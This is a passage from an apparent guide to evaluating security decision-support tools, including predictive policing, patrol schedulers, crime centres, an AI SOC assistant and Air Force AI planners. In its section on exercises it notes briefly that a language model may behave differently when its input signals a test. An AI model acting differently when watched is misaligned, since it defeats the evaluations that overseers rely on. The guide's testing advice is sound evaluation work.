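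Between February and December 2018, the software made 23,760 predictions for Plainfield, about 80 a day. Each specified a type of crime, a police shift and a box about 500 feet square. The reporters excluded 129 predictions because officers had visited those boxes during the relevant shift. They compared the other 23,631 with crime reports, using slightly larger boxes to be generous. Fewer than 100 predictions matched a reported crime, a success rate below 0.5%.

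That rate makes the software look worse than it was, because there were many more predictions than crimes. For robbery and aggravated assault, 32 of 5,722 predictions were right, or 0.6%. But police recorded only 139 such crimes, so if each crime could match just one prediction, even perfect software would have scored 2.4%. The share of crimes that the software predicted is a more useful measure. It was 14% for robbery and aggravated assault (20 of 139) and 7% for burglary (8 of 116).

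The audit has no baseline, because nobody recorded which 80 boxes Plainfield's officers would have picked each day. Crime is concentrated enough that a simple list of the previous year's worst blocks might have done as well as the tool. The Markup cites a Seattle study in which 4.5% of the city's blocks accounted for half of reported incidents over 14 years.

The run may also not have been fully silent. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) cites a testimonial on the company's website in which a former Plainfield sergeant said he trained more than 100 officers to patrol the boxes. But including the visited boxes made no significant difference to the results.

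Geolitica planned to close at the end of 2023, so the audit is now mainly useful as an example of the method. The method worked because victims can report a robbery whether or not police were watching the street, though a 2019 federal report found that only 41% of violent crime victims had told the police. A weapon that stays hidden in a container produces no report, so a silent run of a cargo tool needs the extra inspections.

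### When the tool decides where staff look

Once staff act on a tool's advice, that advice affects what gets recorded. Suppose the cargo agency has two piers, and 1% of the shipments at each contain contraband. Inspectors happened to find slightly more at the north pier last year, so the tool assigns 160 of the 200 weekly inspections there and 40 to the south pier. Over 50 weeks, inspectors find contraband in 80 of 8,000 shipments at the north pier and 20 of 2,000 at the south.

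The records now contain four times as many finds at the north pier, although the piers are equally bad. If the vendor retrains the tool on those counts, it may send even more inspectors north. Replaying the same records would then appear to confirm that choice.

Dividing finds by inspections corrects the error here, since the rate is 1% at both piers. It would not be enough if inspectors also searched more thoroughly where the tool predicted contraband. Random inspections with a standard search procedure give the agency records that the tool has not influenced. The agency should use these records to judge and retrain the tool.

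### Before and after: patrol boats in Boston

A before-and-after comparison needs the same measure, recorded the same way in both periods. It can show that something changed when the agency began using the tool, but another change at the time may have been the cause. The US Coast Guard's experience in Boston illustrates both points.

In April 2011, the Coast Guard began using a program called PROTECT to schedule its patrol boats in the Port of Boston. An, Ordóñez and colleagues (2013), in *A Deployed Quantal Response-Based Patrol Planning System for the U.S. Coast Guard*, describe how it works. Like ARMOR, the airport scheduler, PROTECT treats security as a game. ARMOR assumed that the attacker always picks the best target, whereas PROTECT assumes only that better targets are more likely choices:

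chance of attacking target i = e^(λGᵢ) / (sum of e^(λGⱼ) over all targets j)

G is the attacker's expected gain from a target, and λ measures how reliably the attacker picks the best one. Suppose two targets are worth 2 and 0 to the attacker. The attacker chooses at random if λ is 0, picks the better target 88% of the time if λ is 1, and almost always picks it if λ is 3. In the team's simulations, when crews did not carry out patrols exactly as planned, schedules based on this model of the attacker performed better than schedules that assumed a perfectly rational one.

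#### Patrol patterns

Patrol records from before PROTECT show a clear weekly pattern, with few visits on one day and a spike on another. The most valuable places did not consistently get the most visits. Under PROTECT the quiet day disappeared, and the valuable places got more visits throughout the week. The U.S. Coast Guard also reported, in an undated summary, that the old patterns had gone.

This is good evidence that the crews' actual patrols changed, as well as their schedules. But any scheduler that chose patrols at random would probably have removed the weekly pattern, so the result does not show that PROTECT's more elaborate mathematics was needed. The Coast Guard had also grouped the port's targets into fewer, larger patrol areas, which makes visits per area hard to compare between the two periods.

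Random schedules can look faulty when they are working properly. One user noticed that no patrol had started at 4 a.m. or 4 p.m. in a 60-day test and asked whether the program had a problem. If the program had drawn 60 start times with every hour of the day equally likely, about two hours would have gone unused by chance.

#### The mock attackers

The Coast Guard created a team to assess the port from the point of view of terrorists linked to al-Qaeda. The team examined patrols from before and after the Coast Guard began using PROTECT, and concluded that the patrols had become a better deterrent. This kind of judgement is useful because nobody can count the attacks that patrols deter. But An and colleagues give no scores, and the team was not independent. It had advised boat crews on how to conduct patrols, and its input had helped persuade the researchers to drop the assumption that attackers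 are perfectly rational, so it was partly assessing its own work. A separate team that compared patrol logs from both periods without knowing which was which would have provided stronger evidence.

#### Reports of illicit activity

Before PROTECT, there were no documented reports of illicit activity in the port. Afterwards, crews reported some, although the Coast Guard had not added boats or staff. An earlier account by An, Shieh and colleagues, in *PROTECT*, describes the same change. Both accounts treat it as support for the system, but neither gives the number of reports.

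The crews may have seen more because PROTECT sent them to better places at better times. But they had also received the mock-attacker team's improved guidance, which may have taught them what to look for or encouraged them to report it. The researchers themselves credit the better patrols to PROTECT and the guidance jointly. Boston provides data for only two of the four possible combinations:

| | Old guidance | New guidance |
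|---|---|---|
| Old schedule | Boston before | No data |
| PROTECT schedule | No data | Boston after |

A comparison port with the new guidance and the old schedule would have filled one of the gaps. Suppose reports had risen from zero to six a month in Boston and from zero to five at the other port. The guidance, or something else that affected both ports, would probably explain five of Boston's six, leaving about one for PROTECT. If the other port had stayed at zero, much more of Boston's increase could be credited to PROTECT, although it might still have needed the guidance to work. Without such a port, there is no way to tell from the Boston figures which explanation is right.

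### Matched cases

A matched comparison uses cases from the same period, so a new budget or a change in crime should affect cases with and without the tool alike. The method needs detailed case records, and its results are misleading if staff choose which cases to use the tool on for reasons missing from those records.

The study of Miami's Real Time Crime Center used this design and found that the odds of clearing a violent crime were 66% higher with the centre's help. Arietti (2024), in *Do real-time crime centers improve case clearance?*, notes that the Miami study compared 648 assisted cases with a control sample and found no significant difference in how long police took to clear cases in the two groups. The sample is a reasonable size, so the main worry is how cases came to receive help.

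Video evidence is one possible reason. Barao and Mastroianni (2025), in *Creating Solvability With Real-Time Crime Centers (RTCCs)*, studied homicides and shootings in Hartford and found that police were over four times more likely to clear cases with associated video. Analysts at the city's centre find and study such video, so they may deserve some of the credit, but a camera also has to have been in the right place.

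This could make a centre look effective when it contributes nothing. Suppose police clear 60% of cases with video and 20% of those without, whether or not the centre assists. If half of the centre's cases have video, police will clear 40% of them. If a fifth of the other cases have video, police will clear 28% of those. The odds of clearing an assisted case would then be 71% higher. The Miami researchers' adjustments should reduce this kind of bias, but no study can adjust for what the records omit.

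The Seattle Police Department's *New Analysis* (2026) reports an even larger difference. It covers 220,000 responses to 911 calls over nine months and reports that officers were three times more likely to make an arrest when they worked with the city's crime centre. The announcement does not describe any adjustment for the type of call. If the centre's analysts mostly joined calls about serious crimes in progress, more of those calls would have ended in an arrest anyway. The city has arranged for an independent evaluation.

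### Comparing changes across sites

A difference-in-differences study avoids some of these problems because the sites it compares can differ from the start. It needs several years of records from sites with and without the tool, so that testers can check whether the two groups followed the same trend before the tool was introduced.

*The relationship between crime information centers and crime* (Lawrence, Peterson and March, 2025) uses a related method, synthetic control, which builds a comparison from a weighted mix of places without the tool. The study covers 10 years of data on four district intelligence centres in Baltimore, which combine technology and intelligence to guide patrols and investigations. Results varied by district, but recorded crime generally rose after the centres opened, especially crimes against people and crimes outdoors.

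Lawrence and colleagues think the centres probably detected and documented crimes that would otherwise have gone unreported. If so, a city that judged the centres by recorded crime would have counted better detection as a failure. The records alone can't rule out a real increase in crime. Hospital admissions for assault or a survey of victims would help, because neither depends on what the centres detect.

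#### Staggered introduction

Chicago, whose centres were the model for Baltimore's, opened them in 20 of its 23 police districts between January 2017 and February 2019. Because the openings were staggered, coincidence is a less likely explanation for any improvement. A new state law would affect every district in the same month, whereas a centre should affect its district only after it opens. Districts still waiting for a centre serve as the comparison.

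Arietti analysed 1,932 district-months from 2013 to 2019, of which 443 had a centre in operation. The centres were associated with a 5% rise in the clearance rate for violent crime and a 12% rise for property crime. The average district cleared 117 violent crimes a month, so a 5% rise is about six more a month.

This is much smaller than the Miami result, but the two may be compatible. Chicago police cleared about 40% of violent crimes, so a 5% rise adds two percentage points. Raising the odds of clearance by 66% would lift a 40% rate to about 53%. If the centres had that effect on one case in six and none on the others, the district's overall rate would rise by about two points. Arietti also suggests that the results differ partly because the Miami study covered only the cases that received help. The effect across all cases matters more to an agency deciding whether to buy a tool.

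The violent-crime result is fragile, however. Police can clear a case "by exception" if they have enough evidence for an arrest but can't make one, for example because the suspect has died. Exceptional clearances made up almost half of the cleared violent crimes, not counting homicides. When Arietti excluded them, the effects on violent and property crime were no longer statistically significant. The violent-crime effect also lost significance when the analysis adjusted for neighbourhood conditions in a different way.

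Spillover may have hidden part of the benefit, because a camera in a district with a centre could help solve a crime in a district without one. With smuggling, spillover could even make a good tool look harmful. If smugglers moved from a port with the tool to one without it, finds would fall at the first and rise at the second.

The order in which sites receive the tool can also bias the result. If an agency starts with the sites that have just had their worst year, those sites will probably improve somewhat with or without the tool. Choosing the order at random removes this bias and turns the rollout into a field trial.

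### Watching analysts at work

The Chicago study could not identify how the centres helped. Researchers have to watch staff or read their logs to find out what they do with a tool's advice. The best recent examples of such research come from security operations centres.

Researchers have only begun to study language models in these centres. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), based on interviews with 25 practitioners, lists only two earlier practitioner studies of generative AI there, each in a single organisation. Interviews can reveal worries and habits, but people may not accurately report how often they check a tool's work.

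Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues (2026), in *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations*, placed two doctoral researchers in a multinational company's centre for six months. The researchers worked with staff to build language-model tools for jobs such as writing database queries and tracing the cause of an incident. Staff were sceptical at first but used the tools regularly by the end. This shows that the tools were usable, but it doesn't show that they improved security.

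Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, provide more detailed figures from a university's centre. Two doctoral researchers worked there as analysts and built an AI "Companion" that gathers evidence about an alert, drafts a report, gives a verdict and recommends what to do. Six experienced analysts then used it on 108 live tickets between late April and July 2026. The researchers compared each draft with the report that the analyst filed:

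| Part of the draft | Share of tickets where the analyst kept it |
|---|---|
| Some or all of the text | 91% |
| The verdict | 67% |
| The recommendation | 69% |

In 34 tickets, analysts deleted the recommended action, often while keeping nearly everything else. An agency that measured only how much of the text analysts kept would therefore have greatly overestimated the tool's influence on decisions.

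The disagreements also show that the tool's data sources lacked local knowledge. It rated 40 alerts as uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of those as harmless. Fifteen of the 26 concerned the same kind of network tunnel, which looks suspicious in isolation but is ordinary at a university where students run their own devices. A silent run would have revealed the disagreements, but someone would still have had to ask the analysts why they disagreed.

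For the first four weeks, analysts used the Companion on only 1.4% of tickets. The researchers then added screenshots of the pages from which it had taken its evidence, so that analysts could check a claim without repeating the search. Use rose sharply soon afterward, and in the last four weeks analysts used it on 47.9% of tickets. Other changes may have contributed, including prompts that the analysts wrote for themselves.

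Banstola and colleagues estimate that the Companion saved its three main users 30% to 50% of their time, but the evidence for this is weak. The logs recorded how long tickets took with the tool, but the analysts estimated how long they took without it. Analysts also chose which tickets to give it and may have picked ones that suited it. One of the heaviest users said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion," so a baseline may now be hard to obtain.

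The logs also contain an invented web address that the Companion presented as a suspicious finding. The analyst discovered this by asking where the address had come from. The researchers take this as a sign that analysts stayed alert, but one caught error doesn't show how many others got through, and analysts sent follow-up messages on only 17 of the 108 tickets.

The 67% agreement on verdicts also doesn't measure accuracy, because nobody independently reinvestigated the tickets. In seven tickets, the Companion called the activity malicious and the analyst closed it as harmless. The researchers judged that the Companion was clearly wrong in one and that the other six could have gone either way. If an analyst had dismissed a real intrusion, the study would have recorded it only as a disagreement. To find out who was right, the researchers would have needed some alerts whose cause they already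 knew, such as ones triggered by attacks they had launched themselves.

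## Testing the tool in staged exercises

In a staged exercise, testers create the threat, so they have known answers to check the tool against, which the study of the university's AI Companion lacked. Exercises also suit events that are too rare or dangerous to wait for. A field trial of a tool for finding terrorist weapons in containers could run for years without a relevant case, while an exercise can include several in a day.

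### Discussions, full-scale exercises and covert tests

FEMA's *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020) is the federal guide to planning and evaluating exercises. Four of the seven types of exercise it describes are discussions: seminars, workshops, tabletop exercises and games. In a tabletop exercise, a facilitator presents a scenario and participants talk through their response. They might discover that nobody at the invented cargo agency has authority to override the tool at night. The exercise is weaker evidence of how people would behave, because an officer who promises to check a doubtful ranking may not do it with 200 inspections to assign by eight o'clock.

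In the other three types, staff act in real time. A drill tests one function, such as scanning a container. A functional exercise tests how managers and staff run an operation, but usually only simulates the movement of people and equipment. In a full-scale exercise, people and equipment actually move, and several agencies often take part. For the cargo agency, a functional exercise would be enough to test which shipments officers choose, but testing whether inspectors reach the right containers in time would require a full-scale exercise.

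Controllers feed scripted events, called injects, to the participants. If participants don't react as expected, controllers can prompt them with a "contingency inject". That makes sense in training, but in a test it can hide a failure, because a team that overlooked a container may get a second chance. Testers should score what the team did before the prompt.

Covert tests, in which undercover testers try to get a dummy weapon past staff who are doing their normal jobs, are outside this scheme. FEMA recommends announcing any exercise in a public space beforehand, but a covert test works only if the staff don't know about it.

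### Designing a fair comparison

FEMA's guide is for checking whether an organisation meets its objectives. To measure what a tool adds, the agency testing it also needs teams that do the exercise without it.

People who did not build the tool should write the scenarios, and the developers should not see them before the test. Otherwise the developers could adjust the tool to suit the scenarios, even without meaning to. FEMA calls exercise planners "trusted agents" because they know what will happen in the exercise and normally don't take part. The vendor's staff should therefore stay off the planning team.

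Each team can then work once with the tool and once without it. Suppose the cargo agency has eight teams and two sets of notices, A and B, each with several planted threats. It could assign the teams to these rows by lot:

| Teams | First session | Second session |
|---|---|---|
| Two teams | Set A with the tool | Set B without it |
| Two teams | Set A without the tool | Set B with it |
| Two teams | Set B with the tool | Set A without it |
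| Two teams | Set B without the tool | Set A with it |

Varying the order keeps practice and tiredness from favouring one method, and switching the sets keeps differences in difficulty from doing so. Teams that start with the tool may copy its ideas in their second session, so testers should also compare the first sessions separately.

If the exercise produces written plans, graders should not know where each plan came from. Even with the software's name removed, its plans may be recognizable because they are longer or tidier, so someone should copy every plan into the same template. After marking, graders should guess each plan's source. If they guess correctly much more than half the time, they were not really blind to it. At least two people should mark each plan independently. If they often disagree, the score depends heavily on who gives it.

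Some injects should contain wrong or missing data. An importer's name might be blank, a container might have moved, or a corrected weight might arrive after the tool has ranked the notices. Testers can then see whether the tool changes its ranking and whether officers notice the problem.

The agency should log every override and whether it helped. If officers add four planted threats that the tool ranked too low but remove six that it ranked correctly, they leave the list with two fewer threats, even though 10 overrides might look like careful supervision. The agency should also log how long the whole job takes, from the arrival of the notices to the supervisor's final assignments, because a tool that ranks notices in seconds saves little time if officers spend all morning checking the ranking.

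### The Los Angeles Metro exercise

*Security Games in the Field* (Delle Fave, Brown and colleagues, 2014) describes a full-scale exercise on a Los Angeles Metro line, in which 80 security personnel patrolled 10 stations as they might after a warning of a terrorist attack. The researchers used the exercise to compare a schedule made by people with one from their own software, the Multi-Operation Patrol Scheduling System (MOPSS). MOPSS comes from the research group that developed ARMOR and PROTECT and, like those systems, models security as a game.

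The researchers and the sheriff's department set values for 32 targets, each a separate level of one of the 10 stations, based on passenger numbers and the economic damage that losing the station would cause. The researchers also estimated that most teams had a 0.7 chance of stopping an attack and that a heavily armed type had a 0.8 chance. MOPSS used these figures to choose where each team should go.

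The day had three sessions, each with three hours of patrols and an hour of debriefing. The department's schedulers planned the first session, from 9 a.m. to noon, and MOPSS planned the other two. The researchers compared only the first two, in which officers covered the stations for a total of 450 minutes per session. The third session doubled that to 900 minutes at a busier time of day to test whether officers could follow the software's schedules for longer, and they were able to.

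The human schedulers gave every station 45 minutes of cover, divided into three patrol activities. Even this simple plan took them a full day to make. MOPSS scheduled the same total of 30 activities but gave some stations two and others four. It assigned the heavily armed teams to the most important stations and specified which level each team should patrol. The human schedulers left that choice to the teams, who patrolled the same levels.

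#### Results

Security experts at each station filled in a questionnaire every 30 minutes without knowing who or what had made the schedule. They rated their agreement with 11 statements about security at the station from 0 to 6. MOPSS got a higher average on all 11, but the difference was statistically significant for only four, which were general statements about such things as how efficient the schedule was and whether the patrols gave a strong feeling of safety. MOPSS had the higher average at seven of the 10 stations.

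A two-page version of the paper describes the exercise differently:

| | Full paper | Short version |
|---|---|---|
| Personnel | 80 | 80 |
| Teams | 14 | 23 |
| Length | 12 hours, three sessions | 8 hours, two sessions |
| Statements | 11, rated 0 to 6 | 12, rated 0 to 5 |
| MOPSS rated higher on | All 11 | All except one |

The hours differ because the short version leaves out the third session, but neither version explains the difference in teams or rating scales. In the short version, Delle Fave and colleagues report that MOPSS did worse on a statement about whether the schedule had stopped officers from taking or completing an action. They say the graders could not judge this without seeing the schedules. The full paper may have dropped that statement, which would be reasonable, but its "higher on all 11" result could depend on that omission.

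#### The fixed order

The human schedule was always used first, so any improvement during the day would have favoured MOPSS. By the afternoon, officers from different agencies had worked together for three hours and discussed the morning in a debriefing. Tiredness could have had the opposite effect. Delle Fave and colleagues chose two off-peak periods so that passenger numbers would be similar, but this does not control for practice or tiredness.

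If the two schedules were equally good and practice raised the ratings by 0.3 points each session, MOPSS would appear 0.3 points better only because it went second. With four sessions in the order human, MOPSS, MOPSS, human, practice would add 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 points. Both methods would gain an average of 0.45, and the false difference would disappear. This works only if practice adds the same amount each session, so repeating the exercise on another day with the order reversed would be better still.

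The exercise also compared only one schedule of each kind. Graders filled in questionnaires six times per session at 10 stations, but all the questionnaires were about the same two schedules, so they can't show whether MOPSS would usually produce a better schedule than people.

#### The choice of measure

The graders rated how secure the stations seemed. Visible, well-organised patrols may discourage an attacker, but nobody in this exercise tried to get past them. The ratings are closer to the opinion of the Coast Guard's mock attackers in Boston than to the results of the same researchers' fare-evasion trial, which counted passengers caught without tickets. Undercover testers could have left dummy packages on different levels and recorded how many the officers found.

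The number of patrols does not explain the ratings well. At one station, MOPSS cut the activities from three to two, and its average rating was higher than the human schedule's. At another station, it raised them from three to four, and its rating was no higher than the human schedule's. The researchers think better use of the heavily armed teams and specific instructions about levels made the difference. If so, the department might have got much of the benefit by adding a level to each line of its own schedule. A second human schedule with that change would have been a better baseline.

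The saving in planning time may be the most useful result, since the department would need a new schedule every day during a high-threat period. However, the paper does not report how long MOPSS took. Experts also had to agree on the value of each target before MOPSS could run.

### The Air Force's planning experiments

In 2025 the US Air Force tested AI planning software in three experiments called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In these military simulations, the software suggested courses of action (alternative plans for dealing with a problem), which an emergency manager might also want.

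| Experiment | People without AI | AI | Reported quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1 | No time published | About seven times faster | AI made no more mistakes than people |
| DASH 2 | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | "On par" with people, but some AI plans would not work |
| DASH 3 | About 19 minutes | Under one minute | Usable plans: 48% for people, 97% for the best AI tool |

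For DASH 2, six companies and an Air Force team had two weeks to build tools that matched weapons to targets. Developers watched crews work without AI, then built and adjusted their tools. According to Henley's official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, the final demonstrations compared crews with and without the software, which is the right comparison for a decision-support tool.

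The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* observed that the official account of the results was more enthusiastic than Major General Robert Claude's comments soon afterwards. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), Claude said that not all the AI plans were viable. The errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. An expert has to read a plan closely to catch such a mistake, which uses up some of the time the software saved.

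Two of the tools each produced more than 6,000 plans for about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. If an officer took 30 seconds to check each plan, checking all the plans for one problem would take two and a half hours. Plans per second is therefore a poor measure of how much a tool helps. Better measures would be how long a crew took to choose a plan and how often the chosen plan would have worked.

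#### Usable plans in DASH 3

The third experiment, in Las Vegas in September 2025, included personnel from Canada and the United Kingdom as well as the United States. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* again lists six company teams and one from the Air Force. Participants had an hour to work on problems such as planning a strike, moving aircraft from a damaged base and protecting a drifting Navy ship.

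The large gap between 97% and 48% compares the best tool with people in general. Picking the best of several tools after the test makes that tool look better than it is. If seven tools each produced 30 plans and had a true success rate of 80%, the top score would average nearly 90% by luck alone. The Air Force has not published the other tools' scores or the number of plans, so readers cannot tell how much luck contributed to the 97%. The agency should test the winning tool again on new problems before relying on its score.

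In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), Colonel John Ohlund, who led the work, said the organisers had deliberately put the human participants under pressure and outside their normal training. Most knew air operations best, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. They also used unclassified substitutes for their usual data. The 48% figure is therefore a fair baseline for people facing an unfamiliar crisis, but not for experienced planners doing familiar work.

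People and software received the same briefing, about 20 pages of guidance and figures. The company with the best tool had already reorganised the spreadsheets and rewritten the text so that its software could use them. An agency would have to repeat that work whenever its data changed, and the time of under one minute probably doesn't include that work. Organisers also added weather by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed, so the experiment did not fully test the kind of error that Claude had described.

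Breaking Defense reported that the Air Force evaluated the plans. Neither account identifies the graders, gives their definition of a "viable and tactically valid" plan or states whether they knew which plans came from AI. Blind grading would have been especially valuable because the Air Force both organised the experiment and graded the results.

One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some of the AI plans as "about 80% solutions" that gave her a good starting point. The published figures on usable plans cover people's plans and AI plans separately, so they don't show how good the plans were after someone like Nguyen corrected an AI draft. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating options was only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan. Newer models may write better drafts, but an agency would still need to test the corrected plans.

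### Covert tests at airport checkpoints

Covert tests reveal misses that screeners' records omit, because the testers know how many weapons they carried. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) describes how the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) runs these tests. Testers pose as passengers and try to take guns or simulated bombs through a checkpoint, on their bodies or in their bags.

The detection rates are classified, but some have leaked. In 2015 ABC News reported that screeners had failed 67 of 70 tests by the DHS inspector general's office. Given the sampling error in 70 tests, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 12%. That range applies only to the methods the testers used, which they may have chosen because they expected them to work, so the result does not mean that screeners miss 95% of all weapons. Two years later, *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover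 operation at US airports* (Kerley and Cook, 2017) quoted a source who said a failure rate of 80% was "in the ballpark".

#### Keeping the tests secret and consistent

TSA's Inspection office redesigned its tests in 2016. It chose airports at random from different regions and size groups, and carried out 280 tests of a single bomb scenario. Testers could not return to an airport within a set period, in case staff recognised them. They did not tell the local security director until just before starting, tested several checkpoints at once and left after the first round, because news of a test spreads quickly. The office also decided in advance which results to exclude, such as those from officers who had already faced the same item.

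Another TSA office let airports run their own tests, then sent teams from headquarters to repeat them. GAO compared the two sets of results, which included about 12,000 tests from fiscal year 2017. At checkpoints, the headquarters teams consistently recorded lower detection rates than the local teams, and the difference exceeded TSA's own limit for reliable data.

GAO's airport visits suggested why. At one airport, the official in charge of testing stood at the checkpoint during tests, which could have warned the screeners. At another, a screener said staff often recognised tests because the testers always used the same bag. Local teams also assembled their own dummy bombs, so some may have been easier to find than others. A Council on Foreign Relations article on an earlier GAO report argues that testers should be independent of the people they test. Likewise, the cargo agency should not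 let a port's managers test their own staff, especially if the results affect the managers' appraisals.

Testers also need to try the routes that get the least scrutiny. In fiscal year 2017, only one of the second office's 30 scenarios used the faster lane for passengers whom TSA considers low-risk, although TSA's risk assessment contained 20 attack scenarios involving such lanes. Shipments that a cargo tool ranks as low-risk also get less scrutiny, so testers should hide some of the dummy weapons in shipments that look ordinary.

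#### Finding where the misses happen

Suppose the cargo agency hides 100 dummy weapons over several months and follows each one through the process:

| Stage | Dummies remaining | Lost at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden in shipments | 100 | |
| Ranked in the tool's top 200 for the week | 60 | 40 |
| Kept on the list by officers | 50 | 10 |
| Found by inspectors | 40 | 10 |

Most of the losses come from the ranking, so improving the tool would help more than retraining inspectors. TSA's testers also tried to record a cause, but they had to decide whether a screener lacked knowledge, lacked skill or undervalued the procedure. GAO found that testers often chose one of these by default. Recording the stage at which the dummy was lost requires much less guesswork.

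The agency could repeat the test during weeks when officers don't have the tool. If they then found 30 of 100 dummies, the tool would appear to have led to 10 more finds. But with samples this small, the true difference could be anything from about 3 fewer finds per 100 with the tool to 23 more. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement from 30% to 40%, the agency would need about 350 dummies with the tool and 350 without it.

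Each dummy also needs convincing paperwork, and someone has to remove any dummy that inspectors miss. The agency should keep the dummies out of the tool's training data, or the tool may learn to recognise the testers' habits instead of smugglers'.

Covert test results go out of date when procedures change. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reports that, after a later round of tests, investigators questioned whether the technology could detect threats in shoes well enough to support a 2025 decision to let passengers keep their shoes on. Likewise, a new version of a ranking tool needs new tests.

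### What exercises cannot show

Staff who know an exercise is under way may search more carefully than usual, or follow the tool more closely because managers are watching, so an announced exercise can't show how they behave on an ordinary day. Covert tests can show this only while they stay secret, and frequent tests may make staff more alert than they would otherwise be.

A language model may also behave differently if its input contains signs that it is in an exercise. FEMA advises planners to label exercise documents and messages clearly, so that nobody mistakes them for real ones. Testers can keep the label on everything that people see and remove it from the copy they give the model, as long as the test system can't send real orders.

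People playing smugglers in an exercise have limited time and follow a script or set of rules. They may find an obvious weakness, but they can't reproduce months of probing by someone who profits from success. An exercise also can't measure how many real smugglers the tool would deter.

Testers need to count false alarms as well as misses. Covert tests measure misses, so a tool that flagged every shipment would never miss a dummy at the ranking stage. A short exercise also shows only how officers respond to false alarms at first. At the cargo tool's rate of about 500 false alarms a week, officers would see about 100 in a one-day exercise and 13,000 in six months of live work. By then they might be closing alarms without reading them, even if they had checked every one during the exercise.

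## Running a field trial

Only live work can show whether officers still check alarms properly after six months. Chicago's staggered rollout of crime centres allowed a comparison in live work, but people chose which districts went first. The best field trials assign the tool to ports or weeks by lottery, so that it does not go mainly to the ports with the keenest managers or the weeks with the most staff.

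### What to assign

An agency can assign the tool to cases, periods, teams or sites. Each choice has a typical problem, shown here for the invented cargo agency:

| Unit | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Case | Individual shipments from the tool's list and the officers' list | Tests the lists, not how a supervisor uses them |
| Period | All of one week's notices | Officers may remember what the tool taught them |
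| Team | One group of targeting officers | Teams differ in skill and talk to each other |
| Site | A whole port | Few ports, all different, and smugglers can move between them |

Whole weeks are a suitable unit for this agency's trial because its supervisor draws up one list of 200 inspections every Monday. She would start from the tool's list in some weeks and from the officers' list in others.

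If the agency only wants to know which list is better, it can get an answer sooner by using both every week. In the earlier replay example, the tool and the officers each picked 200 shipments, with 40 in common. Inspectors could open those 40, plus a random 80 of the 160 that only the tool picked and a random 80 of the 160 that only the officers picked. The agency would be comparing both lists against the same week's smuggling. But it would not learn whether the supervisor would have accepted the tool's picks if the choice were hers.

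### Drawing lots and hiding the result

*Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) describes a good way to randomize a trial. Each day in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department, a crime analyst and a forecasting program separately marked 20 small boxes on a map for each patrol period. After both maps were finished, a random number generator decided which one officers would get for the next 24 hours. Nobody knew the choice in advance, so the analyst could not put less effort into the maps that officers would not use.

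The cargo agency could do the same by preparing both lists every Monday before someone outside the targeting unit randomly picks which one to use. It should keep the unused list, which serves as a silent run without extra work.

If the agency tosses a coin each week to decide whether staff use the tool, most of the weeks with the tool could by chance fall in the busy season. To prevent this, the agency can divide the trial into four-week blocks and choose two weeks from each block at random for the tool. Two-week blocks would balance the seasons better, but staff who knew the first week's assignment would also know the second's.

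The agency then has to decide who should not know the result of the draw. It should be kept from inspectors, who might search the tool's picks harder, and from whoever decides whether a find counts as a threat. The supervisor has to know it if the trial is meant to test how she uses the tool. In Los Angeles, the two kinds of map looked identical, and neither patrol officers nor their commanders knew about the difference.

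### Fare inspections on the Los Angeles Metro

A trial needs events frequent enough to count, and fare evasion on trains is much more common than weapons smuggling in containers. Delle Fave and colleagues noted that controlled experiments against real terrorists were not feasible, so the research group behind ARMOR, the airport scheduler, ran a trial against fare evaders. *Game-Theoretic Security Patrolling with Dynamic Execution Uncertainty and a Case Study* (Delle Fave, Jiang and colleagues, 2014) reports the results from 21 weekdays in July and August 2013.

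The trial took place on the Los Angeles Metro's Blue Line, which has 22 stations. The Metro's stations had no barriers, so officers checked tickets on trains and platforms. A team of two patrolled for up to two hours a day, following a schedule on a smartphone. On 11 days the schedule came from a game-theory model that favoured busy trains and stations. On the other 10 it was uniform random, meaning every available next move was equally likely. If the officers missed a train because they were writing a citation, the phone gave them a new schedule starting from where they were. The researchers did not tell the officers which type of schedule they had.

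| Average per 30 minutes | Game-theoretic | Uniform random |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers checked | 96.77 | 60.85 |
| Captures (warnings, citations and arrests) | 15.52 | 9.55 |
| Captures per 100 passengers checked | 16.0 | 15.7 |

The game-theoretic schedules produced over 60% more captures, and nearly all of that gain came from checking more people. If the officers on random schedules had checked 96.77 passengers and caught the same share, they would have made about 15.2 captures, enough to make up 94% of the difference.

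This still benefits a transit police force, since the same two officers caught more fare evaders in the same time. But the share of checked passengers who had not paid was almost the same under both kinds of schedule, so the trial gives almost no evidence that the model could find places where that share was higher. The cargo agency would need that ability. It does 200 inspections a week whatever the tool recommends, so a tool can help it only by making each inspection more likely to find something.

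A much simpler rule, such as going wherever the crowds are, might have worked just as well. Delle Fave and colleagues considered this possibility but did not have time to test it. They expected passengers to learn a fixed pattern eventually.

#### The order of the days

The paper describes the order of the schedules in two ways. According to a note, the team followed the game-theoretic schedule one day and the random one the next, at identical times. According to the main text, the team got one type of schedule each week. Only four of the 10 pairs of patrols matched in length.

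If the schedules alternated daily, both would have been spread across the days of the week. The order would not have been random, though, so anyone arranging shifts could have worked out which schedule came next. The random schedule would also always have followed a day of game-theoretic patrols, which might have led some passengers to start buying tickets. The similar capture rates suggest that this effect was small. If the schedules changed weekly instead, the trial compared only about two weeks of each, and one large event on the line could have caused much of the difference.

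#### Half-hours and days

Patrols varied in length, so the researchers divided them into about 54 half-hour segments. They treated the segments as independent, arguing that officers met different passengers in different places in each one. However, all the segments in one day had the same officers, weather and general level of crowding. If crowds were unusually large at 9:00, they probably still were at 9:30.

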